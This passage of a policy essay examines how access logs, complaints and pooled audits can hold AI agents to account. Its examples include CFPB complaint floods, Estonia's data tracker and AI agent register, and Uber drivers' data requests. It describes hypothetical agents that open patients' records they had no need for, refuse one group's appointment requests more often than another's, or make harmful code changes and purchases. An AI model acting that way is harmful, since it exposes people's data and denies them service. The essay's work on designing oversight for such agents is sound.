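AI makes complaints, like access requests, easier to write. The CFPB's 2025 annual report says language models and AI agents help bad actors "flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions", but it gives no count of AI-written complaints.

In January, the Consumer Data Industry Association (2026) asked the CFPB to check complainants' phone numbers, limit how many complaints could come from one number or internet address, and tell people to contact the credit bureau first. The CFPB added warning pages in February that tell people to dispute credit errors with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days. In June it announced that people opening an online account must verify an email address and a mobile number. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Andy Kim and Elizabeth Warren objected that the law requires no such wait and that the CFPB had not explained how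 people without a phone or email address can complain. They also asked what evidence of abuse the agency had besides the rising number of complaints.

Requiring people to dispute an error before they complain also depends on an accurate record of the dispute. About 90 percent of people who complained to the CFPB about credit report errors said they had already disputed them with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian's rate matched or exceeded the rate consumers reported. The CFPB is considering letting bureaus return complaints from people who have not disputed first. If it does, a bureau with poor records could return complaints from people who had.

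People have less to gain from false reports about an agent's log than from false credit disputes, provided that a report doesn't automatically erase a debt or trigger a payment. But somebody might still report a proper entry to harass a nurse, or a rival firm might file a report to get an agent switched off. A deployer should therefore let reports start investigations but change records only on the basis of the findings.

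### Extending credit disputes to AI scores

Job applicants are trying to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act against AI scores. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software helps large employers rank applicants, in a California court. They allege that Eightfold gathers information that isn't in people's applications and scores each applicant from zero to five on how well they suit a job, without letting them see or correct the result. Eightfold disputes this and says it uses information that applicants share or employers provide.

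A central question is whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, which the Act defines broadly as a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports on them to others. Eightfold could argue that it only sells software that employers use to sort their own applicants. If the Act applies, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute its accuracy.

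That would prompt applicants to look, but it would help them less in disputing the score itself. An applicant can show that the software missed her degree, but she would struggle to show that a score of two out of five is inaccurate. She would need to see the facts behind the score, and the dispute process would need to make the company recalculate the score once she had corrected those facts.

### An intake procedure for agent logs

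The clinic should verify standing, meaning that the person reporting is the one the entry concerns or has her permission, before it discloses what it found. It can start investigating sooner, because the former patient's reference number, 5f21-2218, identifies the read and staff can examine it without telling the caller anything. Someone without a mobile phone should be able to prove her identity by post or in person, and a relative or adviser should be able to report for her. The clinic should also accept reports from people who have no reference number because the log failed to record the read.

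On the same day, staff should preserve the agent's full trace for that run and the waiting list as it stood at the time. They should keep the former patient's own words and documents with the case, where every later investigator can read them. Staff can use categories to sort reports, but a category should never replace what she wrote.

Next, they should group reports by agent and version. A new version begins whenever the supplier changes the model or its instructions, or the clinic changes the agent's tools or permissions. If complaints start after such a change, it is the first thing to check. But staff shouldn't wait for several similar reports before investigating. Once they know that the search included closed waiting-list entries, they can check the other 399 reads for the same fault and find the remaining 29 people that afternoon.

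Someone other than the deployer should decide whether the entry was proper. For a small clinic, this could be a health ombudsman or a panel that several clinics pay for. Sending every report to the outside body would be expensive, and most will be false alarms. The clinic could answer simple reports itself, and the outside body could decide cases where the person rejects the clinic's answer. It should also review a random sample of closed cases, because the FTC found that many people give up. The clinic and the supplier should give evidence, but the decision should bind them.

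The clinic also needs to decide in advance how many reports in a week should pause the agent. Assume, as in the earlier example, that people report 0.1 percent of proper entries. An agent that makes 400 proper reads a week will then produce an average of 0.4 false alarms a week. If false alarms arrive independently, three or more will occur in about 0.8 percent of weeks, or roughly once every two and a half years, so three is a reasonable threshold. An agent that makes 10,000 proper reads a week would produce an average of ten false alarms a week, and the clinic would need a threshold of about 19 to avoid pausing it more often.

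Counting reports alone, however, could miss a real fault. Even if each of the 30 wronged patients had a 7.5 percent chance of reporting, the optimistic target from earlier, three or more would report only about 39 percent of the time. The clinic should therefore also stop the agent after a single confirmed report if the fault could affect other people or the harm is hard to undo, such as when the agent sends someone's notes to a stranger. To make it harder for a rival to trigger a pause, the clinic should count only reports from different people about entries that exist. It can also limit the disruption from a pause by suspending only the agent's access to patient records while the receptionist fills the appointments by phone.

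Finally, the clinic should tell the former patient what it found, within 30 days if it can. A useful reply would be specific:

> You were right. The booking assistant opened your record because its search included people who had left the waiting list. It did not send your notes to anyone. It opened 29 other people's records for the same reason, and we have written to them. We corrected the search on 14 November and checked the next two runs. If you disagree with any of this, the health ombudsman can review it free of charge.

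If the read was proper, the reply should state the appointment or order that explains it.

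## What individual logs leave out, and what pooling them adds

The clinic can send the former patient that reply only because the database recorded the read, she could see the entry, and one entry was enough to reveal the fault. In many other cases, at least one of these conditions isn't met. Better logging would help in some of them, but some harms become visible only when somebody compares many people's records.

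### People who can't see their log or don't complain

Estonia's Data Tracker requires a national digital identity, which many foreigners in the state's databases don't have. In *Märkused avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2026), the interior ministry's IT centre, SMIT, asked the government to exempt services for foreigners from the compulsory tracker. It argued that connecting them would waste public money, because people without a digital identity could never see the entries.

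That would save money but disadvantage people who may have a lot to lose, such as applicants for a residence permit. If people can't open their own log, someone else can still use it. A lawyer could request the entries for a client, or an inspector could check a sample. The state could also print the log for anyone who proves their identity at a service point or an embassy.

People who can see a problem aren't all equally likely to complain. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020), Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, compared the known victims in several consumer protection cases with the people who had complained. Areas with large Black or Hispanic populations had fewer complaints per victim. In the OpenNotes survey, people with less education reported fewer mistakes in their medical notes. A patient who reads little of the clinic's language, or who works two jobs, may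 also not report an odd entry.

Uneven reporting rates can mislead a deployer that uses complaints to decide what to fix. Suppose a clinic's agent wrongly opens the records of 300 patients in each of two districts, and 6 percent of those patients report it in the first district but 2 percent in the second. The clinic receives 18 reports from the first and 6 from the second, so the problem looks three times as common in the first. Phoning a random sample of patients in both districts would correct that impression.

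### Searches that have to stay secret

A suspect could learn from an entry that the police are looking at them, so Estonia's expanded tracker would hide some entries until an investigation ends. Under the early plan that SMIT commented on, whoever was responsible for each database would also have to withhold these entries. SMIT asked the Information System Authority to build one central tool for this instead.

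A central tool would make it easier for an outside inspector to count the hidden entries, draw a random sample and ask for the case number behind each one. It would also attract attackers, because anyone who broke into it might learn whom the police were investigating. Whichever design Estonia chooses, a judge or inspector has to check the hidden entries because the people they concern can't see them.

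Journalists face a similar risk. Teige (2026) writes in *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* that searching for a person in Estonia's business register can reveal that two apparently unrelated companies have the same owner. Anyone can run such a search today. Under the new rules, owners could learn that a journalist had checked their records, but not which journalist.

Withholding the searcher's name may not protect a reporter. If only one reporter has phoned the owner this month, the owner can guess who searched, and move assets or pressure the reporter's sources. The register could delay the notice by a year and leave out the exact date and the searcher's profession. But a stalker could claim to be a journalist, so the register would need to check who qualifies, and an independent body would need to review the hidden searches. A reporter who used an AI agent for the search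 would also leave a trace with the agent's supplier.

### Work inside one database

A log of exchanges between databases doesn't record what happens inside them. RmIT, the finance ministry's IT centre, says in *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamis-kavatsusele* (2025) that officials process far more personal data directly in their own systems than over the X-Road network. Some systems aren't connected to X-Road. RmIT wants the tracker to include these direct lookups and already includes them for some of the ministry's services. The booking agent's reads would also be direct lookups, because it works inside the clinic's own database.

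Copies of registers create another gap in the logs. RmIT explains that an agency may keep a full copy of another register and update it over X-Road every day. The exchange log can then show the update, but not whom the agency's staff or agents look up in the copy.

Like the statistics office, RmIT worries about noise in the tracker. It asked the government to leave out queries between machines when no official is involved, partly to spare agencies the resulting questions. SMIT says the police have reported spending more and more time on citizens' questions about the tracker. But under this rule, an AI agent that ran by itself every night could open anyone's record without leaving an entry, because no official was involved.

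The rule could also hide a lot of traffic. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) reports that X-Road carries several billion queries a year, most of them already between machines, although many presumably start with an official clicking a button. A better rule would depend on what happens to the data. The tracker could leave out the daily update of a copy but include every later lookup of a particular person, whether by an official or an agent.

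### Damage with no name attached

Some of an agent's actions harm people without using any data about them, so those people would find no entry for the actions in their personal access logs. Shi and DiFranzo describe a coding agent that changes a shared software project. The project's history can preserve every edit, and a developer can reverse them. But by then the agent's tests may have called outside services, colleagues may have spent hours reviewing the change, and other people may have copied the faulty version.

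The same is true of wasted money. If an agent orders 500 unnecessary software licences for a city council, every taxpayer loses a little and nobody's record changes. In such cases it makes more sense to attach the log to what the agent changed. Everyone who depends on a software project could see which changes an agent made, and anyone could read the council's list of purchases. Shi and DiFranzo found that 30 of the 63 public documents they examined clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but these documents usually didn't include a procedure for the people affected.

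### A gap that no single refusal shows

Suppose the booking agent also answers appointment requests, and refuses 12 percent of requests from one group of patients and 8 percent from another. It gives a believable reason for each refusal, such as "no suitable appointment this week". A refused patient can't tell whether someone from the other group would have got the appointment.

Comparing 100 requests from each group would probably not settle it. On average the agent would refuse 12 and 8 of them, and a difference of four can easily arise by chance. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies by chance. With *n* requests in each group, it is:

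√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ *n* + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ *n*)

With 100 requests per group, the standard error of the difference in refusal rates is 4.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 4-point gap itself. With 1,000 per group, it is 1.3 points, about a third of the gap. The ranges below assume that the pooled cases show refusal rates of exactly 12 and 8 percent.

| Requests per group | Refusals | 95 percent range for the gap | Chance that a standard test detects a real gap of 4 points |
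|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 and 8 | −4.3 to 12.3 points | 16% |
| 300 | 36 and 24 | −0.8 to 8.8 points | 37% |
| 1,000 | 120 and 80 | 1.4 to 6.6 points | 85% |

Even a clear gap doesn't prove that the agent treats similar people differently. The agent might refuse 16 percent of requests for evening appointments and 6 percent of requests for daytime ones, whoever asks. If 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second want evenings, the overall refusal rates are again 12 and 8 percent. The clinic might still have to justify a shortage of evening appointments that falls mostly on one group, but the remedy would be different. Reviewers can tell the two explanations apart only if the pooled logs include the time each patient asked for.

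The clinic's log may reach 2,000 requests within a few months. If only one patient in a hundred volunteers their data, a patients' group would need to draw on 200,000 requests to collect as many. But patients can say which group they belong to, which the clinic may not know, especially if the groups differ by ethnicity or disability.

### What Uber drivers learned together

Some ride-hailing drivers have combined their access requests. From 2020, drivers for Uber and Ola sued the two companies in Amsterdam to get data about themselves, with support from the App Drivers and Couriers Union, a British trade union, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain and pool their data. The companies argued that seeking data for collective use abused the right of access, but the courts disagreed.

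In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. It ordered Uber to explain how its software assigned rides and set fares, and Ola to disclose the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not properly explained the dismissal of two drivers.

The rulings helped individual drivers understand decisions about themselves. To see how pay had changed overall, Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with drivers and union organisers on *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), which analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers before and after Uber introduced a new pricing system in 2023. Uber's typical share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 percent. Average hourly pay, after inflation but before the drivers' costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Drivers also spent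 more time waiting for work.

A single driver could have seen their own pay fall, but might have blamed a slow month or a bad choice of hours. The 258 volunteers were only a tiny share of Uber's UK drivers and may not have been typical of them. Comparing the same people before and after the change reduces this problem, because an unusually low-paid driver was probably low-paid in both periods. It doesn't remove the problem, because drivers whose pay had fallen most had more reason to join.

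### Audits led by users

Users can also search for a pattern without obtaining any records. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces, and posted test pictures to check. Twitter had tested the software for bias before releasing it and found none. In 2021 a larger study by the company found that the cropping differed from equal treatment by 4 percent in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8 percent in favour of women over men. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) draws on cases like this to argue that ordinary users find problems that organised audits miss, even if they don't know how the software works.

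In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining software that detects toxic comments. Each person rated a small number of comments, and the tool predicted how that person would rate thousands more and showed where the software disagreed. Participants found problems that experts already knew about and some that had received less attention. For example, the software let veiled hate through but flagged slurs that minority groups use about themselves.

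More recent work focuses on getting developers to act on such findings. *WeAudit* (Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people examine generative AI, discuss one another's findings and write reports for developers. A three-week trial and interviews with developers suggested that the system helped people notice harms and describe them usefully.

These audits worked because users could try the software as often as they liked. A patient can't send the booking agent 50 requests with different postcodes without taking appointments from other people. The clinic could instead give a patients' group a test copy of the agent with invented records.

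### Volunteers, bias and privacy

In data donation, people give researchers copies of their own data or install software that collects it. The main weakness is that people who take part may differ from everyone else. Suppose the booking agent refuses 10 percent of requests from each group. In the first group, people it refused are three times as likely to donate their data as people it accepted, perhaps because a campaign reached them. In the second group, they are twice as likely. The donated data would then show refusal rates of 25 and 18 percent, a false gap of seven points that would look more certain as the pool grew.

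Random assignment can help when researchers control part of what happens. For a study published in 2022, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers to test YouTube's controls for unwanted recommendations. Its software randomly decided what a "stop recommending" button did for each person, and for some it did nothing. The most effective control, which blocks a whole channel, prevented only 43 percent of unwanted recommendations. Even if volunteers differ from other people in which videos they dislike, that can't explain a difference between randomly chosen groups of volunteers.

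A patients' group usually can't assign anything at random, so it should ask the clinic for the total number of requests and refusals. If the clinic refused 10 percent of all requests but 25 percent of those in the donated data, refused patients are heavily overrepresented in that data.

Pooling health logs also puts patients at risk, and removing their names does little to protect them. There are about 2.6 million possible combinations of three visit dates in a year of 250 working days, so somebody who knows when a patient went to the clinic can probably pick out their log. The entries may also name staff who never agreed to take part.

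Comparing refusals between two groups takes only four totals, the requests and the refusals in each group, so nobody needs to hand over a log. A patient's phone could add a large random number to each of the patient's counts before sending it to the patients' organisation, and send the random number alone to a second organisation. Subtracting the second organisation's total from the first's gives the true total, and neither organisation learns any patient's counts unless the two collude. This method works only for questions chosen in advance. To look for unexpected patterns, researchers need the detailed log entries, which they should examine on a secure system that releases only totals.

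### Who could pool agents' logs

Unions and patients' groups can recruit people who would ignore a request from a regulator, and they know which questions matter to their members. But one clinic rarely has enough patients for a group to work with, so the group would have to pool logs from patients at many clinics that use the same supplier's agent. Those logs need to be in a common format that software can read, with the agent's version, the purpose, the request and the outcome in each entry.

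Regulators with the power to demand everyone's entries can avoid the self-selection problem, but they have to know where to look. A patients' group could use entries from a few hundred volunteers to spot a possible gap, and the regulator could then check the complete log to see whether it is real. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial model. It lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it doesn't extend to systems like a clinic's booking agent.

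### Estonia's plan to register AI agents

Anyone pooling logs from several organisations must be able to tell which entries came from the same agent. Estonia's planned register of codes for AI agents might help. Prime Minister Kristen Michal says in the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* that it must be clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights".

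Ilves, a former head of digital policy in the Estonian government, compares an agent with an accountant, who files a company's taxes under her own login and with permissions the company has set. An agent that borrows its owner's login, as the booking agent might borrow the receptionist's, has no login or permissions of its own. In the design Ilves described in August, a person would get a second code that looks like their personal code but probably starts with a 9. A separate register would link this code to the person, who could attach limited permissions to it for one or more agents.

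The government originally planned to let people and companies register several agents each. It has since narrowed the plan, and at first only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, says the code will help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and will not give agents an identity of their own.

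The ministry allowed only 12 days for comments on the draft, and practitioners, public bodies and lawyers criticised it, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of objections calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. No other ministry approved it by the deadline. The cabinet approved it anyway on 12 November, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026). Supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

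The most serious objection concerns security. Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, says that registering an agent doesn't make it secure, and that it would need a login and a signature about as strong as a national identity card's. Otherwise, someone who stole the agent's login could use all the authority its owner had given it. The log would then attribute the thief's lookups to the owner's agent, and an affected person would complain about the owner instead of the thief.

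Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. An entry can show at most that a code belongs to a person, not that the person approved a particular lookup. An Estonian working group proposes placing agents' limits in the systems that receive their requests. A health database could then check an agent's permission before returning a record, and log the requests it allowed and refused. In a separate project, described in *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the Information System Authority (RIA) is studying how public bodies verify an agent's authority and keep its actions traceable.

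The code would help affected people only if databases copied it into their logs and the tracker displayed it. An entry could then show that software had made the lookup on behalf of a private individual, and an authority could forward a complaint without revealing the user's name. That would have made the land register searches of 2024 easier to understand, if the two people had registered their programs. Software that uses its owner's ordinary login would still appear in the logs as its owner, and a foreign operator like the one behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh would have no reason to register.

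The code is also a poor basis for pooling logs, because it identifies a person, not a piece of software. The technologist Taavi Kotka, whom Ilves cites, notes that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. To trace a faulty search across many clinics, investigators would need the supplier's name and the version number in each entry. The clinic's booking agent would not get a code at first, since companies can't yet register one.
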